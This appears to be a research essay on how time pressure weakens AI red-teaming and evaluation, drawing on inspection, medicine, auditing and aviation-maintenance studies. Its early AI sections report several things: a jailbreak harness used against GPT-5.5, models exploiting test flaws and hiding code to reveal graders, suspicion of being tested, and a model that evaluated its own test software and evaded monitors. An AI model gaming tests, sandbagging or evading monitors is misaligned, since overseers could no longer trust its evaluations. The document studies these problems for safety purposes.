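People still have to decide which harms automated tests should look for. Feffer and colleagues point out that a test can't rule out harms its instructions didn't cover, and an automated attacker starts from instructions that a person wrote.

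People may also be needed to find the first attack that works. When UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts developed a universal jailbreak and then used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a harness around it, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The harness inserted the jailbreak into each conversation, kept it active over many messages and applied it to all the harmful requests. This is a sensible division of labour, since the experts did not have to repeat by hand a method they already knew worked.

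Someone then has to check the scores. At three minutes each, reading Dreadnode's 573 findings would take almost 29 hours, nearly ten times as long as the attacks took. Reading a random sample of 100 would take five hours and give the scorer's error rate to within about ten percentage points. The reviewer should also sample the refusals, because the scorer can mistake a successful attack for a refusal.

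METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 shows how much review can change a result. The raw results implied that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 13 hours. METR's reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about six hours, OpenAI reports. An evaluator with a monthly quota of models might well have skipped the review and published an estimate more than twice as high.

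METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, and reading the transcripts was not enough to settle it. The model had, for example, hidden code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would score its final answer. Excluding the attempts in which it cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Rerunning the same tests would not have resolved the uncertainty, which came from a judgment about how to treat cheating.

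OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples in every assessment for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and models that underperform on purpose. In one test, Apollo Research let GPT-5.5 believe that high scores might block its release, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. A program that scored only the answers would have recorded a pass and missed this suspicion.

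Models' suspicion that they are being tested is a growing problem for automated audits, in which one AI model tests another in many invented situations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a real choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Until someone does, more transcripts of the same kind will make the results more precise but not necessarily closer to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

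Finally, a person has to check that the program's tests match their labels. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning, because a default setting in Anthropic's software had changed. An automated system repeats such a mistake in every run. Results can also mislead when the settings are correct. During the older attacker's test of Fable 5.1, a safety filter sent 95% of the answered requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that none of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published 9.3% fairly measures the product with its filter, but it is very weak evidence about Fable 5.1 alone.

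### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Developers also use AI models to build and repair the tests themselves. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a short section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. Because they were short of time, staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that tested Opus 4.6, analyze the results and fix problems.

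Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence the software used to measure its abilities, for instance by making a dangerous ability look weaker than it was. Anthropic also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic judged the risk to be small for Opus 4.6 because it believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in this model. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it.

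The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come from tests that Opus 4.6 helped repair. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that Anthropic acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. Anthropic had other evidence, including tests by UK AISI and studies of the model's internal workings, which may not have depended on the same software. But the same card reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, which makes a clean result somewhat less reassuring.

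Anthropic's conclusion about deliberate sabotage still seems reasonable for this model. Ordinary mistakes are probably more likely, though, and neither of Anthropic's reasons addresses them. A model fixing a crash could accidentally change how the software scores a failed attempt, and a hurried engineer might approve the change because the tests now run. The error could raise or lower scores, and nobody would have a reason to look for it if the result seemed plausible.

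Later documents do not show whether the practice has changed. The system cards for Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September have no section on time pressure. Both include Claude's own review of the alignment assessment, and the September card adds a section on possible blind spots in the automated audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of proposed code changes among its safeguards. Those reviews could catch the unexamined changes Anthropic warned about if they cover the evaluation software and the reviewers have time to understand what they approve.

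## What inspection and auditing studies have measured

Few experiments have given AI red teams different amounts of time and compared what they found. Researchers have studied the effects of time pressure more closely in restaurant inspection, medicine and patent examination, because people in these jobs handle thousands of similar cases and their employers often record how long each case takes.

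### Less time per case

Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analyzed 12,017 food safety inspections in Alaska and in one county each in Illinois and New Jersey. They compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so lasting differences in inspectors' strictness or kitchens' cleanliness could not explain the results. Inspectors recorded 3.7% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also recorded about 5% fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time, based on how long the previous inspection there had taken.

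The two effects seem to have different causes. Inspectors who risked finishing late shortened the inspection by 4.3% but found violations at about the same rate per hour, which suggests that they stopped sooner. Late in a long day, inspections were also shorter, but inspectors found fewer violations per hour, which looks more like tiredness. Inspectors also searched harder after finding more violations, and each additional violation at the previous establishment raised the count at the next one by about 1.7%.

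The missed violations are inferred, because nobody inspected the same kitchens a second time. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors saved the cleanest places for the end of the day and found the opposite. Establishments whose inspections threatened to run late had averaged 3.1 violations on the previous visit, compared with 2.3 for the others. However, the effect of a late finish was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for the hour of the day. The effects are also fairly small. In the earlier version, removing both effects would have raised the number of violations cited by about 4.5%. The published paper gives 11%, but this figure also assumes that the extra scrutiny after a bad kitchen would double.

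Each time US patent examiners move up a pay grade, the patent office cuts the hours they get for an application by 10% to 15%, so those at the top get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. After a promotion, examiners spent less time searching for earlier inventions and granted more patents, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Later challenges in the United States, and foreign patent offices' decisions on the same inventions, suggest that the additional patents contained more mistakes.

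Promoted examiners are also more experienced, but experience grows gradually while the time allowance falls all at once, so the reduced time is the more likely explanation. However, a promotion may change other things at the same moment, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

An experiment can avoid this problem by changing only the speed. In a pilot study led by Evgeniya Sokolovskaya, five radiologists read scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed, and four of the five did worse when reading faster. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya said that a larger study at several hospitals, with cases closer to the normal workload, would help confirm the result.

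Other radiology results are less clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study that compared scans radiologists had misread with scans they had read correctly. The misread CT scans had taken an average of 25.8 minutes to read, and the others 25.0. But reading times varied so widely that a comparison of this size could easily have missed a difference of several minutes. Difficult scans also take longer to read and probably lead to more errors, which would hide any effect of haste. In an older experiment with 14 radiologists, nearly all coped with half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

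The best-known study of a deadline concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA prepared a rebuttal and pointed out errors in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged the errors and published new numbers but stood by the conclusion, and said the FDA's own records contained errors too.

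Fierce Healthcare reported that, in the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs. By a simple calculation, drugs approved near a deadline had three times the risk of the others (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 6.5). The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

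It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the safety problems. Reviewers may take until the last weeks to approve drugs they have doubts about, and those drugs might have caused more harm however long the review lasted. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that the deadlines made approvals pile up just before them, but the effect on the quality of the decisions is harder to establish.

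### Which findings go first

It would be reassuring if people in a hurry gave up only the trivial findings. The food inspections offer some support for this. Inspectors distinguish critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness, from non-critical ones, such as improper use of gloves. Ibanez and Toffel estimated the two separately:

| Situation | Critical violations | Non-critical violations |
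|---|---|---|
| Each hour of earlier inspections that day | 2.9% fewer | 4.3% fewer |
| Inspection likely to run past the end of the shift | No clear change | 6.3% fewer |

Inspectors who wanted to get home seem to have kept checking the most important items. The inspection forms may have helped, because they listed the critical items on the first page in two of the three places and marked them in the third. The evidence that inspectors kept checking these items is not strong, because the study's margin of error for critical violations includes a drop of almost 9% in inspections that risked running late.

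Colonoscopy gives the opposite result. A doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then looks for growths while slowly withdrawing it. Many of these growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay et al., 2006) compared 12 experienced doctors across 2,053 screening examinations. Doctors who took at least six minutes on average to withdraw the camera found growths in 28.3% of patients, while faster doctors found them in 11.8%. The slower doctors found advanced growths, which are more dangerous, in 6.4% of patients, compared with 2.6% for the faster doctors.

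The study included only twelve doctors, and the slower ones may have been better or more careful in other ways. Barclay and colleagues called it preliminary. They then had the doctors examine another 2,325 patients, using careful inspection techniques for at least eight minutes each time. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that the share of patients with growths rose from 23.5% to 34.7%, and the number of advanced growths per patient from 0.055 to 0.080.

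Most of this second increase came from small advanced growths, no more than 9 millimetres across. These made up 10% of the advanced growths before the change and 25% after it. The doctors therefore found more than three times as many small advanced growths per patient as before, but only about a fifth more large ones. There was no control group, and the doctors changed their technique as well as their speed. Still, the results suggest that the dangerous growths missed in quick examinations were mainly those that were hard to see.

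A randomised trial with 733 participants found an even larger loss. Each participant had a six-minute and a nine-minute examination, one right after the other, and the doctors counted what the first had missed. The six-minute examination missed 46.9% of the advanced adenomas when it came first, compared with 5.3% for the nine-minute one. The design exaggerates the difference, because the six-minute examination was checked by a longer one that was better at finding what it had missed. But the trial provides no evidence that doctors who hurry still find the dangerous growths and miss only the harmless ones.

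The contrast probably arises because a food inspector knows in advance which items are critical and can check them first. A doctor does not know where a dangerous growth is, or whether there is one, and so cannot prioritize it when time is short. The same seems to hold for radiologists. In a study of 254 errors in reading brain and spine scans, about three quarters were failures to see something, and these were associated with faster reading, at about six cases an hour instead of five.

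Haste can also bias errors in one direction. Frakes and Wasserman found that hurried examiners granted more invalid patents, but applicants were no more likely to appeal against those examiners' rejections. US law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot find a reason to reject it in the time available is expected to grant it. An incomplete search therefore favours the applicant. Similarly, false alarms became less common under time pressure in the experiment with 14 radiologists.

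### Where more time stops helping

Colonoscopy researchers have gone furthest in studying how much time is enough. Simply comparing long and short examinations is misleading because removing growths takes time, so a doctor who finds three will take longer than one who finds none, even if both search at the same speed.

Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026) show how large this error can be in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, a study of 31,780 examinations at seven units in Israel. Their model of individual examinations predicted that doctors would find adenomas in 13.6% of six-minute examinations and 28.2% of ten-minute ones, a gain of about 3.7 percentage points per minute. They then measured each doctor's usual speed using only examinations in which the doctor found and removed nothing. On this fairer measure, each extra minute a doctor usually took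 was associated with a detection rate about 1.5 percentage points higher, and the gain shrank after about seven minutes.

Confirming a flaw takes hours, so a red team that finds five flaws will usually work longer than one that finds none. A client who compared their timesheets might conclude that longer tests find more flaws, when part of the extra time was spent confirming the flaws.

Detection may not level off after seven minutes. In *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020), researchers randomly assigned 1,027 patients to a six-minute or nine-minute withdrawal and used a timer to control the speed. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1% of the six-minute group and 36.6% of the nine-minute group. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of fast and slow doctors, who may differ in skill. The detection rate rose most among less experienced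 doctors, from 23.5% to 36.8%. However, the doctors must have known which speed they were using, and some may have looked more carefully when they had nine minutes.

Longer inspections do not always produce more findings. *Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney and colleagues, 2008) reports results from 23,910 examinations at a hospital that asked all 42 of its colonoscopy doctors to spend at least seven minutes on withdrawal. The share of examinations that met the target rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the doctors did not find more growths of any size. This may be partly because most examinations already met the target, so the rule changed only a minority of them. Doctors can also easily spend a seventh minute without looking any harder. In Barclay and colleagues' second study, by contrast, the doctors changed how they looked as well as how long.

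Giving patent examiners more time seems to save more money than it costs. According to Jotwell, Frakes and Wasserman estimated that it would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs. The savings depend on their earlier finding that rushed examiners grant invalid patents, so any uncertainty in that finding also applies to the estimate.

### Losses the records don't show

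When managers cut the time per case, the damage often doesn't show, and financial auditing offers the clearest examples. Audit firms budget a set number of hours for each part of an audit. In a survey of New Zealand auditors, about half blamed tight time budgets on pressure to keep fees low, and about a quarter blamed poor planning.

An auditor who can't finish within the budget can ask for more hours, but may look inefficient for doing so. To avoid asking, the auditor can sign off a step prematurely, marking it as complete without having done it properly or at all. The auditor can also under-report time by doing the work but leaving some of the hours off the timesheet. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour* surveyed auditors of all ranks at Britain's four largest firms about both practices. In an earlier British survey, 60.5% of auditors named budget pressure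 among their reasons for considering irregular methods that could lead to a premature sign-off. Other reasons included unimportant work (41.1%) and boring work (30.3%).

Premature sign-off and under-reporting of hours both leave records that look in order. After a premature sign-off, the file lists a step as complete although nobody finished it. With under-reporting, someone does the work, but the next budget becomes less realistic. Suppose a step is budgeted at 40 hours and takes 50, but the auditor records 40. The manager concludes that the budget was sufficient and may allow 38 hours next year. The next auditor then has to work 12 unpaid hours or skip part of the step, and the timesheets don't show that the budget was too small.

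In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, senior auditors said they felt deadline pressure more often than budget pressure, and most found it more stressful. Junior staff felt the two pressures about equally. A firm that relaxed only its budgets would probably help its junior staff more than its seniors.

Experiments with auditors mostly use invented cases. In one from New Zealand, 168 accountants said how likely they would be to cut corners under different budgets. They said they would be more likely to sign off a step prematurely when budgets were tighter, but the study did not report the same effect on accepting a weak explanation from a client. Participants in such experiments are predicting their own behavior. Surveys probably understate how common misconduct is, because people may not admit to it. Neither method measures how many accounting errors auditors missed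 as a result.

Missed problems can stay hidden even when everyone keeps honest records. In the earlier version of their food inspection study, Ibanez and Toffel found no evidence that tiredness or a late finish made inspectors' written comments shorter. A supervisor who judged the inspections by how carefully inspectors described each violation would not have noticed the missed violations, because inspectors wrote no comments about them.

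A colonoscopy trial shows that a standard quality measure can barely change even when doctors miss many more adenomas. Four expert doctors examined 200 patients, withdrawing the camera in either three or six minutes, and then examined each patient again for six minutes. The three-minute examinations missed 48.0% of the adenomas and the six-minute ones 22.9%. But the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma was almost the same, at 39.2% and 40.6%. Hospitals commonly judge doctors by this share, which gives full credit to a doctor who finds one adenoma in a patient and overlooks three others.

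AI testing has similar measures. If a report states only that testers found at least one jailbreak in six of eight risk areas, halving the testing time may not change that count, even though the testers find far fewer jailbreaks in each area. The developer would then fix only the reported jailbreaks.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Reading transcripts is probably the part of AI evaluation that most resembles these older jobs. Like a radiologist, the reader searches a lot of material for a few signs of trouble and can't know in advance which items need a slow look. METR's staff, for example, had to judge whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had cheated in each attempt that a monitoring program flagged. With half the time, they would probably have misjudged more of these attempts. The radiology results support this prediction, but an AI evaluator can't estimate how many more from five radiologists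 reading scans.

Red teaming is less like inspection when the system changes between tests. A restaurant inspector who returns to check a repaired fridge will find the rest of the kitchen much as it was, but a developer that changes a model's safeguards after a test may create a weakness somewhere the testers have already searched. The earlier testing then loses some of its value, and the testers have to search again. Kitchens and bowels change little between examinations, so studies of them probably underestimate the total time red teams need.

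These studies also can't establish how much time is enough for a single AI test. Doctors can discuss whether seven or nine minutes is best for inspecting a bowel because bow、els are roughly the same length across patients. The strength of AI safeguards varies far more, and UK AISI found a 40-fold difference between two models. The general pattern of the results applies better to AI testing. In UK AISI's cyber tests, too, gains continued as the token budget grew, but each further gain took more tokens.

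Kitchen inspections also differ from AI tests because kitchen equipment can't react to being inspected. Staff can tidy up when they see the inspector coming, but that doesn't repair a broken fridge. Some AI models, such as GPT-5.5, seem to detect signs that they are being tested. If this changes how a model behaves, extra time would help only if the evaluator used it to make the test more realistic.

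A larger problem for the comparison is that nobody has a complete list of a model's flaws, so nobody can say what share of them a red team missed. Food inspectors, by contrast, work from a code, and the doctors in the repeat examinations could count the adenomas that the first examination had missed.

Two teams working independently can roughly estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It will usually underestimate the number of flaws in AI models, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other as well.

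Red teams have no complete list of flaws to look for, so the encouraging result from the food inspections applies to them only partly. They do know some of the most serious harms in advance, such as help with biological weapons, and can search for those first when time is short. Unfamiliar flaws are more like the small advanced growths in the colonoscopy studies. Testers can't prioritize them, so they are likely to be among the first flaws that a shorter test misses.

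The tendency of hurried work to favour approval also applies in part to AI testing. If testers run out of time while attacking a model's safeguards, they report fewer jailbreaks and the model looks safer. The developer will normally release it on schedule unless someone finds a reason not to, much as the patent office grants an application unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. But hurried measurements of a model's abilities can err in either direction, because too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, while unnoticed cheating, like that of GPT-5.6 Sol, makes it look stronger.

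Automation is the biggest difference between these inspections and AI testing. A developer can run thousands of automated attacks at once, whereas hiring a second doctor doesn't make a bowel examination faster. If the developer can double the computing power, halving the number of days need not reduce the number of attacks. Ibanez and Toffel's results on afternoon tiredness and hurrying to get home don't apply to programs, but they may well apply to the people who choose the attacks, confirm the findings and read the transcripts. Automation gives these people more to read, so it could even increase their time pressure.

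Automated testing can also solve part of the problem with records. An auditor can leave ten hours off a timesheet, but software can log every attempt and every token. If evaluators publish these logs, readers can see exactly how much automated testing preceded a clean result. The logs would not show how carefully a person read the output, though. A reviewer with 500 transcripts and one afternoon could mark them all as checked, as some auditors do with steps they have not completed.

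AI testing is easier to study than any of these older fields in one respect, because a developer can give many teams exact copies of the same checkpoint, randomly assign each team five or ten days, and compare what they find. No two kitchens are identical, and a doctor who removes a growth changes the patient. The colonoscopy trials needed hundreds of patients partly because patients differ so much. With identical copies, only the teams would differ, so a few dozen teams might be enough to detect a large effect.

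## How organisations come to accept thinner checks

Most studies of inspectors and doctors compare a long check with a short one at a single point in time. But organisations repeat their checks for years, and somebody decides before each one how thorough it should be. If a shorter check seems to have done no harm, that person will probably keep it and may later shorten it again.

### How one cut leads to the next

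Suppose a developer normally spends ten days testing each new model. One model arrives late, so the team tests it in eight days. The testers find nothing serious, and nothing bad happens after the release. When a manager plans the next test, eight days seems like enough, and anyone who wants ten has to justify the extra two. Eight days becomes the normal length, and when another model arrives late, the team cuts testing to less than eight days.

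Some invented numbers show how far this can go before anyone notices. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, ten days of testing would find it 90% of the time, and the rate of discovery is constant. The developer repairs every flaw the testers find and cuts the testing time by a fifth with each release:

| Release | Days of testing | Chance that the test finds nothing | Chance of releasing a model with the flaw |
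|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 82.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 8 | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 84.6% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 86.2% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 4.1 | 87.8% | 7.8% |

By the fifth release, the developer is almost four times as likely to release a flawed model. But the tests also find flaws less often, so the models seem to be getting slightly safer. If a missed flaw causes visible harm half the time, the developer has an 89% chance of making all five releases without visible harm.

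A clean report from a four-day test looks the same as one from a ten-day test. But in this example, the chance that a model still has the flaw after a clean test is 8.9% for the four-day test and 2.4% for the ten-day one. A manager who looks only at the results will trust both tests equally and see no reason to pay for the longer one.

A shorter test isn't always worse, since a team that has learned the system and built better tools may find as much in eight days as it once found in ten. Shortening the test is dangerous when the only evidence that the shorter version is good enough is that nothing has gone wrong yet.

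### Cost, effort and habit

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known explanation of why such cuts tend to go in one direction. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as taking place inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency to stay clear of bankruptcy, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

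Staff vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. This variation gives them many chances to discover cheaper or easier methods. He concludes that work will very likely drift to the edge of what is safe and may eventually cross it.

Several layers of protection make this drift harder to see, because when one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident. Whether one team can safely skip a step then depends on what other teams have skipped. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to keep costs down, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if testers accepted a shorter test because the company monitors its models after release, while the monitoring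 team assumed the testers had already found the worst flaws.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, describes the same pressure from the worker's point of view as the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People can seldom be both quick and thorough, so they leave out what seems unnecessary. They are usually right, so the habit lasts. Woods and Cook (1998), in *Characteristics of Patient Safety*, similarly argue that success and failure come from the same ways of working, and that all real work involves trading safety against other goals. They add that organisations which treat safety as sacred still make these trades but stop discussing them openly. An evaluator that can't admit to shortening a test is also unlikely to record what it left out.

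Careful people can stop seeing a problem as a problem for reasons beyond cost and effort. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and approved further flights, and each safe return made that judgment look sounder. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, the engineers were mostly following their organisation's rules and did not think they were gambling.

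*High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) summarizes Vaughan's definition of a weak signal: either the sign has no clear link to a danger when it appears, or people judge the circumstances so unusual that they don't expect them again. A tester who sees a model behave oddly once in 500 attempts has seen a weak signal, and following it up takes hours that a short test doesn't allow.

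### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. A mechanism in the tail called the jackscrew had failed. In it, a long threaded screw turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail, which controls whether the nose points up or down. The nut's threads wear away slowly, so mechanics must grease them and regularly measure the gap between nut and screw.

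The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the threads had worn out and sheared off because the airline had not greased them enough. The history of the greasing schedule is in the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), the full accident report. The airline carried out several levels of routine service, from the frequent A check to the extensive C check, and at first it greased the jackscrew during these:

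| Year | Flight hours between greasings | When mechanics greased the jackscrew |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | Every second B check |
| 1987 | 500 | Every B check |
| 1988 | 1,000 | Every eighth A check |
| 1991 | 1,200 | Every eighth A check |
| 1994 | 1,600 | Every eighth A check |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | Every eight months |
| 2000, after the crash | 650 | Every 650 flight hours |

The airline shortened the jackscrew's greasing interval once, in 1987, and the interval then grew to about five times its 1987 length. In 1991 and 1994 it grew because it was tied to A checks, and the airline allowed more flight hours between those checks. The rule for the jackscrew itself did not change, so the airline could have lengthened the interval without anyone considering whether the jackscrew would tolerate it.

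The intervals for measuring wear grew in much the same way. Mechanics measured the gap at every second C check, which was every 5,000 flight hours in 1985, about 6,400 by 1988 and about 9,550 from 1996. The last change extended the interval only from 26 months to 30, but the airline was also flying its planes more each month and had set no limit in flight hours, so the hours between measurements rose by almost half.

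In the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the board said it could not determine what justification, if any, the airline had given for the greasing extensions of 1988, 1991 and 1994. For the 1996 extension, the airline pointed out that the manufacturer by then recommended greasing every 3,600 hours. The system's designers had originally specified every 300 to 350 hours. The group that set the new interval did not consider the original one, and Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, never consulted its own design engineers about the change.

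To support the longer gap between C checks, the airline reviewed the maintenance records of five planes from a fleet of about 40. The review led it to keep two other greasing tasks on shorter schedules, but nobody separately examined the interval for measuring jackscrew wear. According to the NTSB, the airline and the FAA apparently took the lack of any significant maintenance history for the jackscrew as sufficient reason to check it less often. The board objected that a lack of recorded problems should not normally justify a longer interval for a critical task. Measuring less often also gives mechanics fewer chances to record a problem, so each extension weakens the evidence for judging the next one.

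Mechanics last measured the accident plane's jackscrew in September 1997. They found a gap of 0.040 inches, exactly the maximum allowed, and planned to replace the nut. The airline had no replacement in stock, and notes passed between shifts show that the plane was running late; one reads "Tuesday departure looks doubtful." Three days after the first measurement, another shift's lead mechanic cancelled the replacement and ordered a new measurement. Mechanics measured 0.033 inches five times in a row, and the plane went back into service.

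The lead mechanic later explained that a gap within the limit should never have led to a repair order. The shift notes don't prove the late departure influenced him. But the limit only showed whether the part was acceptable that day. At the rate of wear the manufacturer expected, 0.001 inches per 1,000 flight hours, even a gap of 0.033 inches would have reached the limit after 7,000 hours, but the next measurement was not due for about 9,550. The inspector who took part in the first measurement made a similar point to investigators, asking how much wear was left before the limit if nobody would check again for two years.

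The five matching results were also weaker evidence than they seem, because repeating a measurement with the same tool cannot reveal an error in the tool. The NTSB judged this way of measuring the gap to be very unreliable. In its trials, tools made by Alaska Airlines sometimes gave readings up to about 0.005 inches lower than Boeing's. The airline disputed that it had made the tool used in 1997, which was no longer in working order.

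The plane flew for 28 months and nearly 9,000 hours after that measurement and crashed about two months before the next one was due. Under the manufacturer's recommended limit of 7,000 to 7,200 hours, mechanics would have measured the gap at least 1,800 hours before the crash and could have found the damage. The NTSB named the longer intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing causes. It also blamed the plane's design, which had no backup if the threads failed.

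A longer greasing interval also makes each mistake more serious. If a mechanic misses one greasing on a 500-hour schedule, the jackscrew goes 1,000 hours without fresh grease. On the 1996 schedule, it goes about 5,100. But other airlines' experience suggests that the interval was only part of the problem. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that airlines' inspections after the crash found problems with six of Alaska Airlines' 34 planes of this type and none of US Airways' 62, although US Airways greased its jackscrews at about the same interval.

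The quality of the greasing could explain the difference. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary of the accident, dry residue had blocked the passage that carries grease to the threads. The airline's records listed a greasing four months before the crash. One mechanic normally did this job and signed for it, without a required inspection. US Airways may have stayed safe on the same schedule because it did the job better, in which case its clean record is poor evidence that the schedule was safe for everyone.

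### Time pressure and skipped steps

Flight 261 is a single case, so it can't show how often haste leads mechanics to skip steps. Hobbs and Williamson (2003), in *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, analyzed 619 safety incidents that maintenance workers had described in a questionnaire. People's actions played a part in 96% of them. The study linked time pressure to rule violations and fatigue to memory lapses.

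The Australian Transport Safety Bureau had reported earlier on what seems to be the same survey (ATSB, 2001). It sent about 4,600 questionnaires to licensed aircraft engineers in Australia and got 1,359 back, of which 610 described an incident. Pressure was the most common contributing factor, at 23.5% of incidents. Memory lapses made up 18% of the errors and events in these incidents, and procedural shortcuts 16%. The shortcuts were most closely associated with pressure. Memory lapses were also more closely associated with pressure than with fatigue, so the link between fatigue and forgetting is less certain than the later abstract suggests.

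Most of the shortcuts were well-meant attempts to get a job done. Many engineers believed that managers accepted minor rule-breaking when a deadline was close, even though the same managers told them to follow procedures exactly. The ATSB also found that shortcuts tended to combine with other mistakes. One engineer forgot to fill an engine's oil tank and then, short of time, chose to skip the ground test that might have revealed the mistake. The engine needed extensive repairs. If the tank had been full, skipping the test would have done no harm, and the engineer might have been more willing to skip it again.

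The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about time pressure. Engineers chose which incidents to report and gave their own explanations, and people may prefer to blame a deadline for their mistakes. The survey also collected only incidents. If engineers are under pressure in a quarter of all jobs, finding pressure in 23.5% of incidents would not show that pressure is dangerous. The association between pressure and shortcuts is better evidence because it compares one kind of incident with another.

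### The missing bolts on a Boeing 737-9

A check can also disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries. The four bolts that should have held the plug were missing, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

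Workers had opened the door plug at Boeing's factory in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, but nobody filled in the required record. Somebody closed it the next day, when no technician authorised to do so was on duty. Because there was no record, no quality inspector examined the work. Investigators never learned who closed the plug, and even one of the bolts could have prevented the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

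Boeing delivered the plane about three months before the accident, and the plug moved upward a little with each flight until it came off. Before that, the plane seemed to work normally, so every safe landing would have looked like evidence that the factory had built it properly.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for its factory workers. It also found that the FAA had not made sure that Boeing corrected "repetitive and systemic" failures to follow its process for removing parts. The case supports Rasmussen's point that the loss of one layer of protection can have no visible effect. The repeated failures also fit Vaughan's account of deviations that people come to accept, although the NTSB did not describe them in those terms. The board did not name production pressure as the cause, so the case is not evidence that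 a deadline led anyone to skip the inspection.

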